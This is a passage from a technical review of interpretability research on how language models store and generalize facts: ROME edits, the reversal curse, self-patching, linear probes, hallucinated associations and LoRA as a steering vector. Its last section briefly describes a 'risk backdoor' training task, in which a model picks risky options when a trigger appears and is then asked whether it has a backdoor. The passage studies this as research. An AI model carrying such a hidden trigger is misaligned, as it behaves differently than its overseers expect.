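*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying the edited matrix by any key *k* shows what the edit does:

*Ŵk* = *Wk* + *s*(*k*)(*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *s*(*k*) = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

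For DiCaprio's key, *s* is 1 and the output is exactly *v*\*. For a key unrelated on this measure, *s* is 0 and the output does not change.

In GPT-J, this made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.9% of false facts on the original prompt and 99.1% on rephrased prompts. The edits also affected text beyond the edited sentence. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

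### Questions that miss the edit

The update changes one matrix in one layer, by default layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J, and has its full effect only when the right key arrives there. A question about the citizenship of the star of a certain film doesn't name DiCaprio, so the model has to identify him at the film's title. If his representation forms only in layer 12, layer 6 has already run and can't add "Syria". Even if it forms early enough, it may not match the key that ROME measured at his name. The high accuracy on alternative names suggests that the model often converts different names for a person into similar keys, but identifying someone from a film is harder.

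A question about the currency of his country does name him, so the edited layer can respond. The problem here may be the inserted value, *v*\*. The search for *v*\* rewards only the output "Syria" and doesn't require that later layers can use *v*\* to look up Syria's currency. Balesni and colleagues proposed the same mismatch between outputs and inputs to explain why models can't combine two new facts.

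The model may also have learned some consequences as separate facts. If it learned directly that DiCaprio pays in dollars, this association may remain after the edit and compete with the new one, especially since ROME is designed to disturb other memories as little as possible. These explanations follow from the form of the update and the circuits described earlier, but it is unclear how many failures each one accounts for.

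### The reversal curse as a one-way association

The same update helps explain the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" can't produce A when given B. An MLP maps keys to values, and the forward pass never runs this mapping backwards. In the simplest LoRA update, (*a*·*x*)*b*, an input that matches *a* produces *b*, but the input *b* produces only a multiple of *b*. Getting from *b* to *a* requires a separate association.

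Meng and colleagues report that ROME edits are directional. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If the model worked out both statements from the same weights, one edit should change both. The weight-swapping experiment by Nief and colleagues also supports separate storage. To answer the reversed question, a model trained on one order of the names needed only some of the weights from a model trained on both orders. The first model could therefore already process the question but lacked the association to answer it.

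Some of the logical consequences that Cohen and colleagues tested are also reversals. If Nicholas is Prince's brother, then Prince is Nicholas's brother, but the edit changes the output for Prince's key and not for Nicholas's.

### Does it matter where the fact goes?

Meng and colleagues chose the layers to edit with causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name, restored some of the original activations and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this shows where to edit a particular fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of a ROME edit there:

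tracing effect = (*p*(restored) − *p*(noised)) / (*p*(intact) − *p*(noised))

Editing success and the tracing effect had a slightly negative correlation of −0.13 at layer 6 and almost none at most other layers. They should rise together if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

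These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, where it accounted for at most a further 3.2% of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

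Feng and colleagues reply that the choice of layer matters when one tests a new fact's implications. In their layer-freezing experiment, the model could recall new facts perfectly from either early or late layers, but each location supported only one kind of two-hop question. Hase and colleagues could not have seen this difference because they tested the model on the edited prompt, rephrased prompts and facts about similar subjects. Feng and colleagues conclude that editing methods should write a fact throughout the network.

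The two results are compatible because Hase and colleagues asked whether the location of the old fact predicts where to write the new one, while Feng and colleagues asked which layers the model reads when it derives a consequence. Editing any of many layers can make a model give the new answer, even if its two-hop circuits read only some of those layers. However, the layer-freezing experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on 20 facts at a time, so it doesn't show that writing a ROME edit into every layer would work. Writing several copies of a fact might also do more damage to nearby facts.

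### Consequences that share a gradient

A different approach is to ask which answers depend on the same weights as the edited fact. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured this with the gradients of two answers' probabilities. For a fact *x* and a related fact *y*, each with a question *q* and an answer *a*, they define

GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*aₓ* | *qₓ*), ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ))

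A small training step of size η that raises *P*(*aₓ*) changes the probability of the other answer by approximately

Δ*P*(*a*ᵧ) ≈ η ‖∇*P*(*aₓ*)‖ ‖∇*P*(*a*ᵧ)‖ GradSim(*x*, *y*)

If the two gradients are at right angles, the step barely changes the related answer, however closely the facts are connected in the world. The formula is only a rough guide for ROME and MEMIT because they don't take plain gradient steps.

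Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with both methods, using facts from Cohen and colleagues' benchmark. Consequences with a higher GradSim were more likely to change correctly, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the relationship within each is weak. The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same after an edit.

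Three kinds of failure help to show what the measure captures:

- **Negation.** After the DiCaprio edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar.
- **Repeating the new answer.** When asked which language he speaks, the models often answered "Syria". GradSim was much higher for this answer than for "Arabic".
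- **Other languages.** Edits to the bilingual model Baichuan in one language rarely carried over to the other, and GradSim was mostly close to zero.

GradSim appears to predict which answers an edit will change, whether or not they should change. The abstract links these failures to very low GradSim, but negation fails because GradSim is high. GradSim also uses the old answers, so it can indicate that "English" will become less likely but not that "Arabic" will replace it. Qin and colleagues say that they have shown only a correlation and do not offer a way to improve edits.

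*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts unwanted changes from the similarity of the model's internal representations of two facts, rather than the similarity of their gradients. This needs only part of a forward pass for each fact, so it takes less compute to apply to a large collection. The paper uses "ripple effects" for the unintended changes that follow an edit, whereas Cohen and colleagues use the term for changes that ought to happen.

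### The knowing–using gap

Fine-tuning can change every layer, so it should avoid some of the limits of a single-layer edit. But Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuned models also recalled new facts almost perfectly and rarely combined them. They call this the knowing–using gap and measure it in two ways:

Δ*A* = *A*(memorization) − *A*(generalization)

Δ*T* = *T*(generalization) − *T*(memorization)

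Δ*A* is the difference in accuracy at the end of training. Δ*T* is the delay between the epoch when the model has memorized the facts and the epoch from which it answers the combined question correctly ten times in a row. To measure the delay, the researchers trained four models on the facts for one question at a time, for 30 epochs:

| Method | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to reliable chaining | Final chaining accuracy |
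|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.8–10.9 | 15.0–16.9 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.1–2.6 | 4.4–7.9 | 0.30–0.61 |

The average time to reliable chaining includes only the runs that achieved it, while the average time to memorize also includes runs that never chained reliably. The difference between the columns therefore only approximates the delay.

Training on one question at a time also makes chaining look easier than it is. In the Mecasermin example, the two training answers are a protein and a drug. When the test question asks for a drug, the model can repeat the only one it has just learned. This may be why accuracy was so much lower when the models learned 1,000 facts together. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed between 0.08 and 0.18 with 100 to 10,000 facts, so overloading the model doesn't seem to explain the gap.

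The models did much better at intersection questions, such as which protein carries two given drugs. After learning 1,000 facts, their accuracy was 0.77 to 0.98. But a model can answer such a question by recalling the carrier of just one drug, because the same protein is the answer to the training question about each drug.

### Moving a fact to another layer

To find out whether a failing model holds the information it needs, Dai and colleagues used self-patching. For the chained question about the embryo, it works as follows:

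1. Run the question and save the residual-stream vectors at the tokens of "embryo", the head entity, after layer *i*.
2. Run the same question again and put these vectors in place of the ones at the same tokens after layer *j*.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the model now answers "Mecasermin".
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

When *i* and *j* are equal, nothing changes. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues used on pretrained facts, only moves vectors to earlier layers, while self-patching also moves them to later ones.

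Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. By this measure, chaining accuracy rose to between 0.18 and 0.54, which is 2.2 to 6.2 times the unpatched accuracy, depending on the model and database. Moving vectors from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. Moving them into the last layers didn't help, probably because attention had already carried the information about the head entity to the end of the prompt.

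The researchers infer that fine-tuning stores usable facts in layers that the reasoning path doesn't use, which they call knowledge–circuit misalignment. The late source layers fit the earlier suggestion that the bridge entity appears too late for the second lookup. The early source layers don't fit it, because moving an early vector into a middle layer skips the layers in between, so the model does less computation at those tokens. Perhaps the skipped layers overwrite something useful, or the early vector is closer to the middle layers' usual input.

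The team repeated the scan throughout training, again with the facts for one question at a time. Patching rarely helped before a model had memorized the facts. Around the time of memorization, patching some pairs of layers began to produce the right answer. In successful runs, the number of working pairs grew until the model could answer without patching, while in failed runs it stopped growing before that point. At the moment of memorization, at least one patch already worked fully in 73% of the eventually successful runs for Llama 3.1 8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B, while the unpatched models could answer in only 12% and 5% of these runs.

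Dai and colleagues think the fact stops spreading because the training gradient becomes too small. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's score is *p* − 1. At *p* = 0.99 this is only −0.01, so further training does little to move the fact to where a chained question could use it.

### Is the patch finding the fact or getting lucky?

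These results show how well the best patch works when the experimenter already knows the answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question gets 1,260 attempts with different source and target layers. Some might succeed just by disturbing the model.

Dai and colleagues tested this by inserting the vector for an unrelated entity. In Qwen2.5-3B, this raised chaining accuracy from 0.114 to 0.184, compared with 0.542 for self-patching. However, the control copied each vector only into the same layer it came from, so it had just 36 attempts per question. It recovered about 8% of the failed questions. If attempts were independent, 35 times as many would recover

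1 − (1 − 0.079)³⁵ ≈ 94%

of the failures, whereas self-patching recovered 48%. Patches at neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the true figure for a fair control is probably much lower. But the published control can't show how much of the gain comes from moving the right information and how much from having more attempts.

Other results suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. The best pairs of layers cluster together instead of being scattered at random. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, patching the head entity recovered 64% of failed questions, compared with 14% for a random position. This is a better comparison, although the patch changes more when the name has several tokens. Vectors from the original training question also worked in much the same layers as vectors from the chained question, with a correlation of 0.80 across pairs. The useful information therefore doesn't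 seem to depend on the wording of the chained question, but some layers may be more sensitive to any change. Testing the unrelated entity across all pairs would help settle this, as would choosing one pair on some questions and testing it on others.

Asking the models to write out two reasoning steps required no knowledge of the answers, and it raised chaining accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.124 to 0.390. That is not far below the 0.504 that self-patching reached with the best pair for each question.

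### Training the middle layers to match later ones

The best evidence for the idea comes from a change to training that uses neither the answers to test questions nor any patching. Dai and colleagues call it layer-wise representation self-distillation. While the model learns single facts, an additional loss pulls the head entity's vector halfway through the network towards its vector three quarters of the way through:

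*L* = *L*(answer) + λ · mean(‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖²)

The mean is over the tokens of the head entity, and λ sets the strength of the additional loss. For this loss, the training procedure treats the late vector as fixed, so that only the layers up to the middle one learn to match it. Accuracy on chained questions, averaged over three runs, was:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With self-distillation, λ = 1 |
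|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.085 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.096 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.089 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.157 |

Accuracy improved in all 12 comparisons between runs with the same random seed, and the models still recalled about 98% of the individual facts. The researchers chose the two layers using chained questions on Qwen2.5-3B, so that model's result may be slightly inflated. They then used layers at the same relative depths in the other models.

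The effect of the loss depends on which tokens and layers it is applied to. In Qwen2.5-3B, applying it to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, and aligning two late layers helped only a little. Accuracy also rose, from 0.102 to 0.159, when the researchers pulled layer 18 towards layer 11, so the benefit doesn't depend on copying from a late layer to an earlier one. After training with λ = 1, the middle and late vectors were almost identical, so the layers between them added almost nothing at the entity's tokens. The method may work because it forces the model to store the fact by the middle of the network, where the layer-freezing results suggest a first-hop fact is most useful.

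Even with self-distillation, the models got more than four fifths of the chained questions wrong. The additional loss makes information about "embryo" available earlier, but it doesn't train the model to use an internal representation of IGFBP3 the way it uses the word "IGFBP3". Shi's method trains something similar by matching an entity's description to its name. Combining the two methods would show whether new facts fail mainly because they are in the wrong layers or in the wrong form.

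## Which existing knowledge a new fact can build on

How a model represents its existing knowledge also seems to affect what it can learn next. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) test this by attaching arbitrary labels to facts that models have already learned. For example, a pretrained model has learned that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. The researchers assign each continent a random animal, such as the crab for Europe and the zebra for Asia. They fine-tune the model to link Paris with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra, without mentioning continents, and then test which animal it links with Munich. No pretraining text contains the answer, so a model that reliably answers such questions correctly must be using something it had already learned about what Munich and Paris have in common.

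Models build on existing facts well for some relations and badly for others, even when they can recall those facts. Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if it supports generalization beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task.

The inference from Paris to Munich is weaker than the implications in most of the earlier experiments. Paris having the crab doesn't strictly imply that Munich has it too, just as growing up in France doesn't strictly imply being a native French speaker. Mehri and Schütze call this statistical generalization. The design resembles that of Feng and colleagues' study of training order, which used an invented relation between cities and animals, but here the underlying facts come from pretraining.

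### Measuring what a model can build on

The training texts present the labels as details from an invented novel in which every place has an animal as its emblem, such as the crab for Italy. The model therefore learns something about a novel, not a false claim about Italy. It sees each fact 80 times in four wordings, and the researchers test it with a fifth. After fine-tuning, every model gave the right label for all its training subjects in every relation, so a failure on Munich can't be due to incomplete memorization.

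To predict which relations would generalize, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily a linear probe could read their answers from the pretrained model. They ran the model on prompts such as "Paris is located in" and recorded the activation *h* at the last token of "Paris". Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, then reduced this activation to 16 numbers:

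*z*ₖ = *v*ₖ·(*h* − μ) / σₖ, for *k* = 1 to 16

Here μ is the average activation, *v*ₖ is one of the 16 directions and σₖ is the spread of the activations along it. A linear classifier computes a score for each continent from these numbers. The researchers divided the training subjects into ten parts and predicted the continents in each part with a probe fitted to the other nine. The measure of linear readability is

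readability = probe accuracy − baseline accuracy

Both accuracies are class-balanced, so each continent counts equally regardless of how many places it has. The baseline always gives the most common answer. With five continents, it would score 0.20, so a probe with an accuracy of 0.85 would give a readability of 0.65. The probe never uses the animal labels or any of the places in the final test.

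This measures prominence as well as linearity. If the continents differed only along a direction in which places vary little, the 16 components could miss that difference.

This probe reads only the subject's position, so it can miss facts that the model recalls elsewhere. Nief and colleagues found that models retrieve some facts mainly at the last token of the prompt. Such facts might be inert because the vector for "Munich" doesn't contain the answer when the model learns the new label. Mehri and Schütze did not trace where their models retrieved each fact, so this explanation is untested.

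### Readability predicts generalization better than recall

The experiments covered 70 relations, such as a company's headquarters or the language of a town's country, in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, Mehri and Schütze calculated the correlation between readability before fine-tuning and accuracy on new subjects afterwards. They also measured recall, the pretrained model's accuracy on the original relation.

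| Predictor of generalization | Correlation across relations, range over 11 models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, controlling for four properties | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.90 means that readability accounts for about 81% of the variance between relations. The four properties are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. To control for them, the researchers remove the part of each measure that these properties predict, then correlate what remains.

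The choice of labels hardly mattered. In a model with two billion parameters, replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93. New random assignments of animals to answers gave almost the same result.

Recall may matter more when the facts have no shared structure. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined how fine-tuning affected a model's knowledge of identifiers in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. After fine-tuning, the model gave the right identifier for 5.8% of the terms that it had previously got wrong and that were missing from the fine-tuning data. These successes were concentrated in the 40 terms whose identifiers it had occasionally produced before fine-tuning, when its answers were sampled with a lot of randomness. Generalization to the other 338 terms was negligible. Identifiers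 are arbitrary numbers, so knowing one is little help in predicting another. Fine-tuning probably made weak memories easier to retrieve here, rather than extending a label to a whole group.

### What the wrong answers add

If a model wrongly assigns Munich the zebra, which stands for Asia, the error can be translated back into the original relation as the answer "Asia" for Munich. Mehri and Schütze did this for 37,571 errors and checked whether each wrong answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers for that subject or among the pretrained model's top three. When several explanations matched an error, they divided the credit equally among them. For comparison, they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors.

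The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% after shuffling. The pretrained model's own top three received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So if the probe misclassifies Munich as Asian, the fine-tuned model is more likely to assign it the zebra, even if the pretrained model can correctly place Munich in Europe.

This result is useful because it compares subjects within the same relation. Factors that are the same for every subject in a relation, such as the number of answers, can't explain why one subject gets a particular wrong label. But the probe explains only a minority of the errors.

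### Why the correlation doesn't show cause

Mehri and Schütze didn't experimentally vary how readable a relation was, so something else could make a relation both readable and easy to build on. One candidate is how often its subjects and answers appear together in pretraining. The study's controls covered how often "Paris" appears but not how often it appears together with "Europe". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that co-occurrence frequency strongly correlates with whether a model represents a relation linearly. Above a certain frequency, a good linear representation was very likely even early in pretraining.

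The two measures are also similar by design. The probe learns which places are in Europe, and fine-tuning teaches the model which places have the crab. Both use the same set of places for training and are tested on others. The classification problem is the same except for the label names, so some correlation is expected. It is still informative that such a simple probe predicts the fine-tuning result so well, because fine-tuning changes every weight and could in principle use facts that the probe can't read.

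A causal test would change readability while keeping recall constant. For example, researchers could remove the probe's directions from the activations during fine-tuning and check whether this reduces generalization more than removing random directions of the same size. They would also have to check that the model can still recall the original facts.

### When the link is arbitrary

Models extend the crab label to new places, even though nothing about Europe makes it appropriate. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that this tendency produces both correct inferences and hallucinations, which are false statements presented as facts. If a model has learned about people who live in Paris and all speak French, it will infer that Raul, who also lives in Paris, speaks French. If they all write code in Java, it will infer that Raul does too, although living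 in Paris is no reason to use Java.

They tested this on five open models with 100 invented people and five pairs of facts and implications in each experiment. Each pair applied to 20 people. The models learned the fact for all 20 but the implication for only four, and the researchers then tested the implication for the other 16. In one experiment, the pairs matched real cities with their languages. In another, the researchers shuffled the languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The remaining pairs had no real connection, such as a country of birth and a programming language. The table shows the mean rank of the trained implication among ten options:

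| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

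A random order would give a mean rank of 4.5, but a model that had learned only that "codes in" is followed by a programming language would get 2.0. The ten options are the five facts and the five implications, and such a model would rank all five languages first. Of the 20 results for false or unrelated pairs, 17 are below 2.0, some only slightly. The evidence that models extend arbitrary associations is therefore good overall but weak for some combinations, and Qwen 2 7B mostly failed to learn the wrong languages. Huang and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the best test result for each model and type of pair, which makes all the ranks look somewhat better.

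They repeated the test using the names of 500 real people from PopQA, a set of factual questions. Ten birthplaces were randomly paired with ten sports, and half of the people appeared in training with both a birthplace and a sport. If a model ranked the ten sports above the other ten options but in random order, the correct sport would have a mean rank of 4.5. The five models' mean ranks were between 0.68 and 3.30, although the result for Llama 3 8B is too uncertain to interpret. This suggests that the effect also occurs with real names, which a model may already associate with other facts.

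It is debatable whether these answers are hallucinations. In the training data, everyone born in Brazil whose programming language is known uses the same one, so it is reasonable to guess that the next person born there does too. Mehri and Schütze count essentially the same behaviour as success when a model gives Munich the crab. An association becomes harmful when it reflects a coincidence in a small set of training texts and the model states the result as a fact about a real person.

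The ranks also don't show that models use the same internal mechanism in both cases. For cities and their real languages, a model could retrieve the city and then use what it learned about the language in pretraining, as OLMo-7b apparently did for John Doe. For countries and programming languages, it has to learn the link from the four examples. Huang and colleagues did not examine the large models' activations, so their argument for a shared mechanism relies mainly on a much smaller model.

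Fine-tuning can also cause hallucinations without any such association. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only facts the model already knew. Forgetting old facts seems to be a separate problem from drawing unjustified conclusions about new ones.

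### A model with one attention layer

Huang and colleagues explain the spread of associations with a transformer that has a single attention head and no MLP. Besides its output matrix, an attention head has a value matrix, which determines what information the head takes from a token. In the simplified model, the score for an answer *a*, given a person *s* and a relation *r*, is

score(*a*) = *W*(*a*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *r*), where *W* = *W*(output) *W*(value)ᵀ

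One version of the model learns the output and value matrices separately, while the other learns their product *W* as a single matrix. If the separate matrices are large enough, both versions can represent the same answers, so any difference in behaviour must come from training.

Suppose Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and Kenji lives in Tokyo and speaks Japanese. Raul lives in Paris and Mia lives in Tokyo, but the training data don't mention their languages. The table shows the weights the theory predicts, up to an overall scale. Where the two versions differ, the number in brackets is for the merged matrix.

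| Answer | Alice | Kenji | Raul | Mia | "lives in" | "speaks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| Tokyo | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| French | ½ | −½ | ½ (0) | −½ (0) | −½ | ½ |
| Japanese | −½ | ½ | −½ (0) | ½ (0) | −½ | ½ |

The model works out which language Raul speaks by adding his column to the "speaks" column. With separate matrices, French scores ½ + ½ = 1 and Japanese scores −½ + ½ = 0, so the model answers "French". With the merged matrix, both languages score 0 + ½ = ½, so the model can only guess between them. Both versions answer all the training questions correctly.

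### Why separate matrices generalize

With separate matrices, every person and every answer has its own vector, and the score for a pair is the product of the two vectors. Training on Alice pulls the vectors for "Paris" and "French" towards hers, and so closer to each other. When the model learns that Raul lives in Paris, his vector moves towards the one for "Paris" and therefore also towards the one for "French". In the merged matrix, a separate number links Raul to French, and no training example pushes it above the number that links him to Japanese.

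Huang and colleagues make this precise by asking which weights gradient descent approaches if training continues after all the training answers are correct. Many sets of weights fit the data, but gradient descent tends towards small weights that still separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. For the merged matrix, "small" refers to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For separate matrices, it refers to the squared entries of both matrices, and the smallest possible total for a given product is

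½(‖*W*(output)‖² + ‖*W*(value)‖²) = ‖*W*‖\*

The right-hand side is the nuclear norm. A matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and the nuclear norm is the sum of these strengths. The norm is lower when the same pattern can serve several purposes.

In the example, only the columns for the four people matter, since the relation columns are the same in both versions:

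| Languages of Raul and Mia | Sum of squared entries | Strengths of the patterns | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at zero | 3 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 |
| Filled in | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Filling in the missing languages adds four nonzero entries, so the merged matrix leaves those entries at zero. But the filled-in version needs only one pattern, which separates Paris and French from Tokyo and Japanese. This gives it a lower nuclear norm, so the separate matrices favour it. The relation acts rather like a steering vector, shifting the answer from cities to languages for every person.

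For new people, the theory predicts that the right implication will beat every wrong answer by a margin of at least

min(√(*m*(train) / *m*(test)), 1)

where *m*(train) is the number of people per group whose implication appears in training and *m*(test) is the number whose implication does not. With four and 16 people, as in the experiments on large models, this is 0.5. With 40 and 160 it would also be 0.5, since only the ratio matters. A few examples can therefore be enough to spread an association to many people, whether it is true or not.

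Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and implications, with a trained implication for only one person in each group of four. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices generalized, which is consistent with the theory. In a similar experiment, that version also generalized when the vectors for people and answers had only four dimensions.

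For the separate matrices, the proof shows that training approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for a minimum, but not that this point has the lowest nuclear norm. Huang and colleagues conjecture that it does under mild conditions. The guarantee also assumes that the model pays equal, fixed attention to the person and the relation. Their result for the merged matrix is stronger. If all possible answers start with equal weights, the merged matrix can never do better than guessing among the implications, even if attention is trainable.

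The model also explains only one kind of out-of-context reasoning. It can't look up Raul's city and then that city's language, because it has just one layer. Like the simple network that Lin and colleagues used to explain the identity bridge, it adds up scores, and its answer is a direct association. It needs at least one person in the training data with a known language, whereas OLMo-7b could infer John Doe's language from fine-tuning sentences that didn't mention any. The theory could cover that case only if pretraining had already aligned the vectors for "Tokyo" and "Japanese". Because the theory assumes training on all the data at once, it doesn't explain why the order of facts and implications matters.

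### Comparing the two accounts

Both accounts predict that a label spreads between subjects with similar internal representations, whether or not the label makes sense. In the experiments by Mehri and Schütze, the similarity has to exist before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data doesn't include the fact that Paris and Munich are both in Europe. But in the one-layer model, the people start out with nothing in common, and training on their cities creates the similarity.

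If success depends on readability, models should do well on some relations and badly on others, even with equal numbers of examples. The one-layer model has no such difference between relations and predicts that success depends on the share of people with a trained implication. It also predicts no difference between true and false associations, but the large models learned the real languages more easily than the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to existing knowledge that the one-layer model leaves out.

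*Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) connects the two accounts. It compares the scores a model gives to cities after "X lives in the city of" with those it gives to countries after "X lives in the country of". For some pairs of prompts, a single matrix can approximately convert the first set of scores into the second. When this linear relationship is strong, teaching the model a new city is more likely to change its prediction for the country too. The model generalizes correctly if the matrix links cities to the right countries, but hallucinates if the link is strong and imprecise.

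Researchers could separate the accounts by choosing relations that a model recalls well but a probe can't read, and adding the original facts to the fine-tuning data. The data would then include both the new fact that Paris has the crab and the old facts that Paris and Munich are in Europe. The one-layer model predicts that this will create the missing similarity and make the inert facts active. Repeating the facts should help much less if the obstacle is how pretraining stored them. Researchers could also apply the probe again after training on the repeated facts alone. If generalization improved only for relations that had become more readable, the two accounts would probably be describing the same process at different stages of training.

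## Fine-tuning as the addition of a steering vector

If a model already represents a concept clearly, fine-tuning may only have to strengthen it. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that this explains several surprising cases of out-of-context generalization. In their account, LoRA fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the input, so it works like a steering vector. The vector pushes the model towards a general concept, such as caution. Circuits learned in pretraining already use this concept for many purposes, so adding the vector also changes answers to questions unlike those in training.

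Adding a steering vector is simpler than storing a fact. To store where people live, a network has to add "Tokyo" for John Doe and another city for Jane Doe, so what it adds must depend on the input. For a disposition such as caution, it can add the same vector for every question.

### Four tasks

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, on four tasks from earlier studies. Betley and colleagues devised the two tasks about risk, and Treutlein and colleagues devised the two about hidden cities and functions.

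| Task | Training questions | Out-of-context test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Choose between two options, where the right answer is always the risky one (or always the safe one) | Say whether it is risk-seeking or cautious |
| Risk backdoor | Choose the risky option if the prompt contains a trigger, and the safe one otherwise | Say whether it has a backdoor |
| Hidden city | Give distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities | Name the city and answer other questions about it |
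| Hidden function | Give the outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name | Describe the function in words and in code |

In one of the risk questions, the model chooses between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, an earlier account of the risk experiments, reports 288 such questions. The questions don't label either option as risky, and the options appear in random order, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the same letter. In the city task, a single distance leaves many candidates, but several distances and directions together identify the city. The model therefore has to infer something that no single training example states.

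### One layer and one direction

Wang and colleagues used rank-64 LoRA to train additions either to all three MLP weight matrices in every layer or to only the output matrix of one layer's MLP. They left the attention weights unchanged in both versions.

On the task with risky or safe choices, a LoRA adapter (the trained addition) in a single layer did as well as adapters in every layer, as long as that layer was roughly between 20 and 30. Layer 22 was about the best. The best layer was 2 for the hidden function 3*x* + 2 and 15 for the hidden city of Tokyo.

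A single-layer adapter changes nothing in the layers below it, so up to a fixed scale, it changes the MLP's output at each token by

δ(*x*) = *BAx*

where *x* is the vector of the MLP's neuron activations at that token. With rank 64, δ can combine 64 independent directions differently at every token. The researchers computed δ at 40 tokens, of which 20 came from the end of a training example and 20 from the end of a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then measured the absolute cosine similarity of all 780 pairs. In every task except the backdoor, for which they don't report this measurement, nearly all the values were close to 1. The adapters had mostly learned to use one direction out of a possible 64.

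This doesn't show that the added vector is constant, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking the absolute value ignores sign. Two additions would still score 1 if they pointed in exactly opposite directions, or if they pointed in the same direction but one was a hundred times longer. The evidence is slightly better for the risk task. In the interim report, the additions at about 90 tokens of a passage on poetry had similarities close to 1, except at the first token, and these were apparently not absolute values.

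### Replacing the adapter with a vector

A more direct test is to remove the adapter and add a fixed vector in its place. Wang and colleagues extracted such vectors in two ways. One used the first principal component of the additions at 20 tokens. The other scaled these additions to the same length and averaged them. For a resulting direction *u* of length 1, they set the size from the adapter's average output along it:

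*v* = *c u*, where *c* = mean(δ·*u*)

On the hidden function, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in some early layers but were less reliable and generalized less well overall. A fixed vector therefore captures much of what the adapter does, but apparently not all of it.

The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch, freezing all of the model's weights and using gradient descent to learn only the vector added to one MLP's output. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on the out-of-context tests. In the interim report, LoRA reached about 97% accuracy on risk questions that the model had not been trained on, and a vector trained at layer 22 did even better than an adapter at that layer.

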